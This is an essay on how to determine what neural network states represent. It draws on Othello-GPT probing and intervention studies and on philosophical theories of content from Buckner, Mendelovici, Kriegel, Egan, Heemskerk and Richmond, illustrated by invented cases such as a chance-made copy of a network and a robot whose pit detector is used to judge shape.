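In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A player who has no legal move must pass.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves and argued in *Emergent World Representations* that it had learned to represent the board. This claim is useful for comparing methods because anyone can work out the true board from the moves, and several groups have studied the same network.

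### Reading and editing the board

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. Neither copy received the rules or a picture of the board. The first copy's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the second's 5.17% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained with one of the four possible openings left out still had an error rate of 0.02%.

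They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe did badly on the network with random weights, so it probably wasn't computing the board state by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not linearly.

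To test whether the network uses the board state, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for it. They repeated this in each later layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. On 1,000 boards that can occur in a game, the network made an average of 0.12 errors after the edit, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially good evidence that the network uses the board state, since no training game could have taught it which moves follow from those positions.

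### From "black" to "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% with black and white labels.

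A simplified example shows why the labels make such a difference. Suppose the network has a direction whose score *m* is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another whose score *p* is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when *m* and *p* are equal, so its colour depends on the product *mp*. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bp* + *k*:

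| Disc | Player to move | *m* | *p* | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | 1 | 1 | *a* + *b* + *k* |
| black | white | −1 | −1 | −*a* − *b* + *k* |
| white | black | −1 | 1 | −*a* + *b* + *k* |
| white | white | 1 | −1 | *a* − *b* + *k* |

The two scores for black add up to 2*k*, and so do the two for white, so no choice of weights can make both black scores higher than both white ones. Li and colleagues' probe succeeded because a non-linear probe can compute the product. The linear probe could still recognise empty squares. If half the squares were empty and it guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right 75% of the time, the accuracy Nanda and colleagues found.

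Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a classifier that labelled each disc by the player who placed it, ignoring later changes of colour. With black and white labels, this classifier got 80% of squares right and the linear probe got 74%. With labels relative to the player about to move, the classifier got 81% and the linear probe got 99%. So the linear probe's score with relative labels shows that the activations contain information about which discs have changed colour, but its score with black and white labels doesn't.

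The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. A network that uses these labels can apply one set of rules to both players. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

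They tested the new labels by adding a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. A single edit can't distinguish "mine" and "yours" from "black" and "white", because turning a black disc white also switches it between "mine" and "yours". But a fixed "mine" vector has to produce a black disc when black is about to move and a white one when white is. If it had worked for only one player, about half the cases would have kept nearly three errors each, and the average would have been well above 1.

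The episode shows that a probe's result can depend heavily on the content the experimenter chooses in advance. Most people would describe an Othello board in terms of black and white, and with those labels the representation seemed non-linear. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and it could affect their own labels too.

Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" is nearly opposite to a vector that records that someone has played on the square. The direction might therefore represent that the square is missing from the list of moves, rather than that it has no disc on it. In ordinary Othello, discs never leave the board, so the two labels agree on all 60 squares where players can move.

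In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello. In one, DelFlank, players remove enclosed discs, so a square can be empty even though someone has played on it. Linear probes could still read which squares were empty, so in those networks the information isn't just a record of past moves. This doesn't settle what the direction represents in the original network, whose training didn't require it to distinguish empty squares from unplayed ones.

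### A board or a collection of local rules

If the network works out legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying their probes and the network's own output step to every layer. From about move 30, halfway through a game, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and did so more often as the game went on. The pattern was similar when they looked only for the squares that make those moves legal. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to have a second, simpler way of finding legal moves late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be legal anyway.

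Some researchers suspect that the network tracks the board with a large collection of local rules rather than a general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that follows one such rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who made the move. The rule ignores who owned those discs before and whether there is a disc on D4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network must correct it.

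To find out how much of the network follows rules like this, Singh, Wen and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. The researchers then switched off the neurons whose rules included a particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a certain move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

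This is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh, Wen and colleagues conclude that their rules miss some of the network's mechanisms. They give the example of circuits, described by Maar, that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow rules of this kind.

Finding local rules doesn't show that the network fails to represent the board. Many of the rules have conditions such as "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", so the neurons that implement them need information about those squares. The network could also represent who owns a disc even if it computes this from many unreliable rules. Someone who estimates the time from the light, the traffic and her own hunger has a belief about the time, although she has no single method for working it out. The dispute is mostly about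 how the network computes and uses the board, which is a separate question from what its states represent.

The network trained on championship games gives more reason for doubt. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found this network can predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games didn't have these problems. The championship network's behaviour suggests that it often doesn't rely on the board at all. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe had also done worse on this network, with an error rate of 9.4%, but that score alone might have suggested only that its board was slightly less accurate.

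Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the original experiments to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy and finding very similar board features across the models. They consider this much stronger evidence for a model of the board. The results suggest that the finding isn't limited to one architecture, but they don't help to choose between two labels that fit every model equally well.

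Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, a variant in which a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. A disc therefore permits different moves in the two games. They found that directions from probes for ordinary Othello could edit the board state in DelFlank almost as well as directions from DelFlank's own probes. This suggests that the directions represent whose disc is on a square rather than which moves the disc permits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the directions for the two games were only moderately similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.67. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that adding vectors in all eight layers at once may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

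### Comparing the verdicts

Li and colleagues also produced a kind of attribution map, but it is less useful here because it scores squares on the board instead of the moves in the input. They scored each square by editing its state and measuring how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the high-scoring squares were the ones that made the move legal.

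When a move enclosed several discs in a line, only the disc next to the new one had a high score, as the rules imply. Suppose a player encloses two of the opponent's discs. If the nearer one belonged to the player instead, the new disc would no longer enclose anything along that line. If only the farther one belonged to the player, the new disc would still enclose the nearer one, and the move would remain legal. The map is good evidence that the edited states have the role of discs on a board. But the edits depend on the probe's labels, so the map isn't an independent check on those labels.

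The other is self-report, which is impossible for this network because it can only output moves. Here are the verdicts for the network trained on random games:

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Linear probes read "mine" and "yours" with 99.6% accuracy, but black and white with only 75% | Favours "mine" as the content of a single direction |
| Role | Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board | Favours "mine", but late in the game the network also finds moves another way |
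| Attribution | High scores fall on the squares that make a move legal, but the scores are for squares and not input moves | Fits "mine", but assumes the probe's labels |
| Self-report | The network can only output moves | None |

By the first three methods, this network carries information about the board and uses it to predict moves. The tests for information and role give conflicting results for the championship network, where a probe can recover much of the board but the network's predictions often don't fit it. They also conflict late in the game, when the network sometimes predicts the legal moves before the probes can recover the correct board.

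The activations also contain information about legality. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied square, failing to enclose any discs, and playing out of turn. They did not test whether changing these states affects what the network does, leaving that to future work.

None of these tests fully separates "mine" from a label based on what a disc permits. Nanda and colleagues' probes read almost every square, presumably including discs that could change owner without affecting any legal move. This counts against the label "a square that permits this move", because those discs don't fit it. But the label could be revised to "a square that would permit this move if the squares around it were right". In a network trained only to predict legal moves, a disc's owner matters only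 through the moves it could permit, so the revised label fits the same results. Researchers could try to separate the two by training a network to predict the winner as well, since every disc counts towards the final score even when no legal moves remain.

"Mine" could also mean either the discs of the player about to move or the discs of the colour assigned to that move number. Nanda and colleagues used the second meaning, counting black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs on even-numbered ones. The two meanings can differ after a pass, because the list of moves doesn't record passes. Garg found that the network still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time after a pass, which suggests that it usually registers the pass, although some squares are legal for both players. Testing the probes only on positions after a pass would show whether the "mine" direction follows the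 player or the move number.

No test can distinguish "black" from "belongs to the player who moved first" either, because the network never receives any information about colour and black always moves first. The evidence favours "mine" over both as the content of a single direction. But *m* and *p* together determine a disc's colour, and these tests don't show whether the network ever combines them to represent it.

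The squares raise the same problem of swapped labels as hot and cold. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists the convention that matches each token to a square among the assumptions needed to connect the network with the game. If someone rotated the board by 180 degrees and renamed every square to match, the starting position and the rules would stay the same, and every legal game would still be legal. Internal roles alone therefore can't show whether a direction is about A1 or the opposite corner, H8. Only the convention for reading the tokens determines which, and the network's training data would suit either convention equally well.

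## Where superficial and deep characterisations of content come apart

People can disagree about what makes a state represent horses even when every test suggests that it does. They can also agree about what a state responds to and what it does, yet disagree about what it represents. Invented examples isolate the disagreement about content by removing uncertainty about the network itself.

### The same weights with and without a history

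Suppose engineers train a network to recognise horses, and a faulty machine elsewhere fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the network's weights. This chance network is the counterpart of Swampman, and we shouldn't expect one to occur. Even for a network with only 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, random bits would match the weights about once in 10<sup>2408</sup> attempts.

The two networks have the same activations in every layer when given the same photograph. So a probe trained on one gets the same score on the other, every ablation and patch has the same effect, and every feature gets the same label. If these tests show that a direction *d* represents horses in the trained network, they show it equally well in the chance network.

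For the trained network, informational, functional-role and teleological theories could all assign *d* the content *horse* and disagree only about the deep nature of that content. An informational theorist would explain it by what *d* correlates with, a functional-role theorist by what later layers do with *d*, and a teleological theorist by why training kept *d*. But training kept nothing in the chance network, so on a strict teleological theory, *d* represents nothing there. The theories then disagree about superficial character too. If the tests are reliable for the chance network, this is a mismatch case and counts against the teleological theory.

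A teleological theorist could reply that the tests aren't reliable in such cases. Suppose a forger accidentally makes a banknote identical to a real one. It passes every inspection, but it isn't money because no bank issued it. Inspection is a good way to identify money only because notes with the right features nearly always come from a bank. Similarly, the tests are reliable only because states that behave like *d* nearly always come from training or design.

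This reply seems consistent, but it makes it harder to say what content explains. Both networks label the same photograph "horse" through the same steps. If the content of *d* helps explain how the trained network succeeds, it is odd that the chance network can succeed in the same way without that content. The teleological theorist can say that content explains why *d* exists, but many people also expect content to explain what *d* does now.

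A teleological theorist can still use a theory-independent verdict as evidence about a network's history. Chance almost never produces a working horse detector, so if the network contains one, the theorist can infer that someone trained or designed it. The verdict doesn't show whether training rewarded detecting horses or fences, so the theorist would also need to examine the training data.

Landau and Keren think it would be hard to explain what language models can do with a theory based only on biological evolution. They prefer Shea's view, on which Swampman's states would gain content as it learned from feedback.

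If engineers continue to train both networks on the same photographs in the same order, the networks will receive the same updates and remain identical. On Shea's view, the chance network's states would presumably gain content at some point, although no measurement would distinguish it from the trained network before or after that point. If both networks already classify nearly every photograph correctly, the updates will hardly change their weights. Shea could still hold that the chance network's states gain content, because feedback can stabilise a state by preserving it as well as by changing it. But if people only use the chance network and never give it feedback, its states might never gain content.

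### Content that depends on later learning

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) bases content on how a system would correct its mistakes rather than on the system's past. On this theory, a state represents whatever property it would probably come to indicate better in its environment if error-correcting learning revised it.

Buckner illustrates this with a predictive autoencoder, a network that predicts the next state of its own input. It compares each prediction with the actual input and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Because it has fewer hidden units than inputs, it can't memorise everything and tends to learn groups of features that reliably occur together. For Buckner, a state's content is the property underlying the group of features the state is coming to track, even if it still responds to other things.

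At the zoo, Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty". Her cat concept had never excluded tigers, but Buckner argues that it still meant *cat* because she would learn to tell cats and tigers apart. A frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets as if they were flies lacks this kind of content, though it may have a simpler kind that comes from evolution or conditioning.

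The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food and guard it when another raven can see them, but this might show only that they respond to the other bird's visible gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later, when a peephole was open and the researchers played sounds of another raven, the ravens guarded their own food even though they could see no other bird. Buckner takes their use of this new cue as evidence that they represent seeing itself.

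This theory seems to treat the two networks alike, since the same learning process would revise them in the same way. But it may still depend on history in two ways. Buckner's definition requires the learning process to function properly, and many philosophers explain proper functioning by what something was selected to do. He also builds this kind of content from simpler indicators that evolution or earlier learning has already shaped, and the chance network has no indicators with that history. A defender who wanted to treat the networks alike would have to explain both proper functioning and the indicators without appealing to the past.

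Buckner sets aside systems that learn from labels supplied by a person, because the person has then done what a theory of content should explain. An ordinary horse classifier would therefore not qualify, whatever its history. A language model comes closer to qualifying, since it learns by predicting text and its errors are corrected against that text. But people mostly use these models with fixed weights, and it isn't clear whether the ability to revise the weights belongs to the model or to its engineers.

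On Buckner's view, tests on a network's present weights show what a state indicates now, which may not be its content. To find the content, a researcher would also need to keep training the network and see how the state changes. Suppose a network predicts the next frame of a video, and the direction that responds to horses also responds to cows on dark nights. If the cows often walk into the light a moment later, and the direction gradually stops responding to them as training continues, this would be evidence that its content is *horse* rather than *horse or cow on a dark night*.

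### A pit detector used to judge shape

In the colour case, people could agree that an experience tracks reflectance but disagree about whether it represents reflectance. A similar question can arise for a network. Suppose a robot uses a camera to pack goods. In its training pictures, every round object was an orange or a golf ball, with small pits on its surface, and every flat object was smooth. The network learned a state *t* that responds to pits but not to outlines. When *t* is active, later layers predict that the object will roll, and the robot cups its fingers around it.

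| Object | Surface | Shape | State *t* | Prediction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | pitted | round | active | rolls | rolls |
| Ceramic tile | smooth | flat | silent | stays still | stays still |
| Billiard ball | smooth | round | silent | stays still | rolls |
| Cork tile | pitted | flat | active | rolls | stays still |

With equal numbers of each object, *t* would correctly indicate pits every time and roundness half the time. Input attribution for *t* would give high scores to the object's surface rather than its outline. These results favour interpreting *t* as *pitted*. But if a researcher activates *t* while the robot looks at a ceramic tile, the robot cups its fingers and predicts that the tile will roll. These effects make sense if *t* represents the tile as round.

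It matters whether the network itself uses *t* as a sign of shape. If the network only printed the word "round" and the staff decided how to pack the object, the network would not use *t* to predict rolling or choose a grip. Cappelen and Dever's anchoring might give the printed word the content *round*, but tests of the network's internal processing would give little reason to assign that content to *t*.

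Even when later layers make the predictions, a tracking theorist can say that *t* represents pits. Then *t* correctly represents the cork tile as pitted, and the mistake is in the connection to later layers, which amounts to a false assumption that pitted things are round. A person who correctly notices that a tile is pitted could make the same mistake by concluding that it will roll.

To choose between the descriptions, researchers could look for uses of *t* where pits matter and shape doesn't. For example, suction cups grip pitted surfaces badly, so if the robot also uses *t* to avoid suction on pitted tiles, *pitted* explains more of its behaviour. If it uses *t* only to predict rolling and choose a grip for round things, *round* gives a simpler account of what *t* does. That advantage would be slight, because the other description, with its false assumption, predicts the same result for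 every intervention. A person could often settle the matter by introspection, since she can usually tell whether she noticed the pits or just took the object to be round.

The example differs from the colour case in that the state *t* is sometimes right about shape, whereas Mendelovici thinks that nothing is ever red. Suppose the owners move the robot to a warehouse containing only cork and ceramic tiles. If *t* represents roundness, it is now wrong every time it is active. Yet the robot can still sort the tiles perfectly if it puts everything it cups its fingers around in one box, which would make this a case of reliable misrepresentation. If the owners retrained the robot for this job, a teleological theorist might say that *t* had gained the function of indicating pits and was no longer wrong.

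### Whether a network has anything for introspection to find

Mendelovici would probably not expect *t* to have a hidden content that better tests could reveal. On her theory, all original content arises from consciousness. As Woodward explains in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, she thinks unconscious information processing in the visual system has at best what she calls TR-representation, a weaker kind of representation based on causal relations. She says the same of the visual system's built-in assumptions and of unconscious rules of grammar. She treats a driver who gets home "on autopilot" differently, because she thinks the driver probably experiences the road without being aware of the experience.

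If a network isn't conscious, its states are like unconscious processing in the visual system, so they would have none of the content that people find by introspection. The argument from mismatch wouldn't apply, because it compares what a state tracks with a content found independently, and a state with only TR-representation has no such further content. A researcher could correctly say both that *t* tracks pits and that it has the role of a roundness signal. For Mendelovici, the tests would be useful for accurately describing those causal relations, but they wouldn't reveal intentionality.

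Mendelovici thinks that believing the Acropolis is in Athens consists in being disposed to accept that one represents this. A language model may say, when asked, that it represents the Acropolis as being in Athens. But on her theory, this presumably wouldn't be enough for belief unless the model's acceptance were a conscious thought.

Kriegel (2013), in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, keeps both kinds of description by distinguishing objective representation, which is what a state tracks, from subjective representation, which is what it presents to its subject. He imagines a brain in a vat that receives the same stimulation as his own brain, but from a machine. When the machine is in state S1, the brain has an experience like that of seeing an apple. Kriegel thinks the experience represents S1 objectively and an apple subjectively, so there is no point in asking which one it really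 represents.

He gives other cases to show that either kind of representation can change or occur without the other:

| Case | What the state tracks | What it presents to a subject |
|---|---|---|
| A person looking at an apple | an apple | an apple |
| The brain in a vat | the machine's state S1 | an apple |
| A person with inverted colours looking at snow | white snow | something black |
| A thermometer | temperature | nothing |
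| A soul alone in empty space with the same experiences as a person | nothing | whatever the person's experiences present |

The robot's state *t* objectively represents pits. It subjectively represents roundness only if it presents an object as round to some subject. If the robot has no subject, *t* is like the thermometer's state and doesn't represent roundness in either sense.

Kriegel considers several ways to explain subjective representation in terms of tracking. The one he finds most promising requires one state to monitor another. If the monitored state tracks one thing but the monitor represents it as tracking another, the monitored state subjectively represents the other thing. His main worry is that a brain in a vat would probably have needed states that track apples in order to learn to detect them, and it has never had any contact with apples.

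A network might not have this problem. Suppose the robot also has states that track round outlines, and a monitor that has learned to detect those states. If the monitor also responds to *t*, the network treats *t*, a pit detector, as a roundness detector. On this account, *t* would subjectively represent roundness, and researchers could look for the monitor by intervening on the network. But Kriegel doesn't endorse the account, and a monitor may not be enough to present anything to a subject. On his distinction, the existing tests can establish what a state objectively represents, but claims about subjective representation need evidence about such a monitor or about experience.

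Many naturalists, who explain content in terms the sciences can accept, don't treat consciousness as a condition for having content. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, notes that writers such as Shagrir, Millikan and Piccinini appeal to how a state guides behaviour, where guiding behaviour means making success more likely. Heemskerk considers this too loose, because the presence of flies might make a toad more likely to feed even if the toad can extract information only about small black dots.

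The robot has the same difficulty. During training, objects with pits were also round, so a state that responded to either property would have made a successful grip more likely. One could favour *round* because cupping works on round things, or *pitted* because pits activated *t*. If guiding behaviour is enough for content, tests of *t*'s role give evidence of what it represents, even if we don't know whether the network is conscious. But the tests may still leave more than one candidate for what *t* represents.

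### Content as a gloss on the explanation

Frances Egan would say that the search for the true content of *t* is mistaken. As Heemskerk reconstructs her argument, an explanation of a cognitive ability specifies what mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it computes that function, and what the mechanism's states reliably vary with in normal conditions. Egan calls this the theory proper and treats content as a gloss on it. A neuroscientist might say that a brain state represents a face, but "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved line" would fit the correlations too.

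For the robot, the theory proper would include the facts that *t* varies with pits, that it also varied with roundness in training, and that later layers use it to predict rolling. Adding that *t* represents roundness would change none of the theory's predictions. On Egan's view, no test could reveal any content of *t* beyond these facts. The tests would still be useful, because they establish the facts that the gloss summarises, and a badly chosen gloss could mislead people about those facts.

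Heemskerk accepts Egan's conditions for making content part of the theory proper and argues that some content meets them. The conditions are that scientists distinguish states partly by their content, and that something other than ease of communication determines what the content is. His example is Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of macaque brain cells that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face with 25 numbers for shape, based on the positions of landmarks, and 25 for appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others to appearance, but both kinds combined their inputs by taking a dot product. Heemskerk concludes that the two kinds of cell can be distinguished by their content but not by the mathematical function they compute.

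One might object that a more detailed mathematical description would distinguish the cells, since each multiplies its inputs by different numbers. Heemskerk replies that these numbers seem arbitrary until one mentions the external features they correspond to. Egan could answer that the theory proper already includes such correspondences. But Heemskerk thinks content is narrower than correlation, because it is limited by what earlier stages of the system can detect and later stages can decode.

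Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A researcher could tell the colours apart from the firing rate, but if every later neuron responds to any rate above 50 as it does to 50, the system can't distinguish them. He acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could decode, and that the brain's use of the information was a hypothesis. Researchers could test such a hypothesis more directly in an artificial network.

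The limit on what earlier stages can detect seems to favour *pitted* for the robot, because the layers before *t* don't distinguish round outlines from flat ones. Heemskerk could call this a discovery about content, but it depends on his account of what limits content, which Mendelovici would not accept as neutral. A method that assumed his account would fail the standard's first condition, that the verdict must not come from a theory of content. Egan could also add everything Heemskerk says about encoding and decoding to the theory proper and still decline to call it content. No experiment on the robot seems able to settle that disagreement.

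Heemskerk agrees with Egan that many ordinary labels are glosses. He thinks "face" is one because, unlike "shape", it is not precisely defined in Chang and Tsao's study. By the same reasoning, the label "horses" for a network's feature would be a gloss unless someone specified in measurable terms what it covered.

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that researchers' interests partly determine what neural states represent. Their simplest example has two neurons that respond to two features of the world, *X* and *Y*:

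*n*<sub>1</sub> = ½*X* + ½*Y* and *n*<sub>2</sub> = ½*X* − ½*Y*

If *X* is 6 and *Y* is 2, the neurons have the values 4 and 2. Neither value alone reveals *X* or *Y*, but their sum is *X* and their difference is *Y*. The pair of neurons therefore carries information about both features.

Mante and colleagues (2013) found something similar in monkeys that watched moving red and green dots and reported either the main direction or the main colour, depending on a cue. Most individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of features, but the researchers could read motion along one direction in the whole population's activity and colour along another on the same trials.

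Hacohen and Vishne say that neuroscientists would treat this neural state as representing both motion and colour. But they argue that representation is exclusive. If a state represents red, then its being active when no red is present is an error, so it can't also represent something else in the same respect. A state can have two contents only relative to different factors, just as someone might be legally married to one person in one country and to another elsewhere. These factors could be two biological functions, but both exist in nature, and nothing there selects one over the other. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the researcher selects one by focusing on it, so the content depends partly on the researcher.

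This conclusion seems too strong. The sum and the difference of the two neurons can be treated as separate vehicles, each with its own content. Hacohen and Vishne object that the physical vehicle is the whole population, but they also say that a population can misrepresent one feature while correctly representing the other. That suggests each direction can be right or wrong independently, without anyone choosing between them. Similarly, each of the two marriages can be valid under its own country's law even if nobody is thinking about that country.

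They limit their claim to representations as neuroscientists use them, but a similar view of networks would fit the robot better than it fits the monkeys. The state *t* varies along only one direction, so the two contents can't be assigned to different directions. One could say that *t* represents pits relative to its causes and roundness relative to its uses. On this view, a verdict would be incomplete until the researcher said whether she was investigating causes or uses, and two researchers could give different verdicts without contradicting each other.

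In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks that philosophers should ask what talk of representation does for scientists before they ask what representation is. He thinks it helps scientists use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. He compares this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers understand its gears by describing them as representing astronomical relationships, which then serve as a model of how the gears should move together.

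On this approach, scientists call something a misrepresentation to mark a case where the model doesn't fit, which they may then study or set aside. A mineralogist similarly treats some crystals as imperfect examples of a type. Richmond says that selection makes such models more likely to be useful but isn't necessary for them to work. Describing *d* as representing horses should therefore be equally useful for the trained network and the chance network.

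Richmond calls his approach methodological nominalism. He distinguishes it from deflationism because it leaves open whether representation is a real property. Critics say that deflationists must either deny that brains really represent anything or give a definition of representation like everyone else's. Richmond avoids this choice by not offering a definition. His account can therefore explain why a label is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the label is true in some further sense.

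Some labels are still better than others when judged by usefulness. Richmond discusses cells in the hippocampus whose activity correlates with both where a mouse is and which way it intends to turn. The correlation with turning exists only because mice move to one side before they turn, so location gives the better model. For the robot, *pitted* would be better for predicting when *t* will be active on new objects, and *round* for explaining why the robot's grip worked in training. A theory-independent verdict would be as useful as the model it recommends, and it could change with the question being asked.
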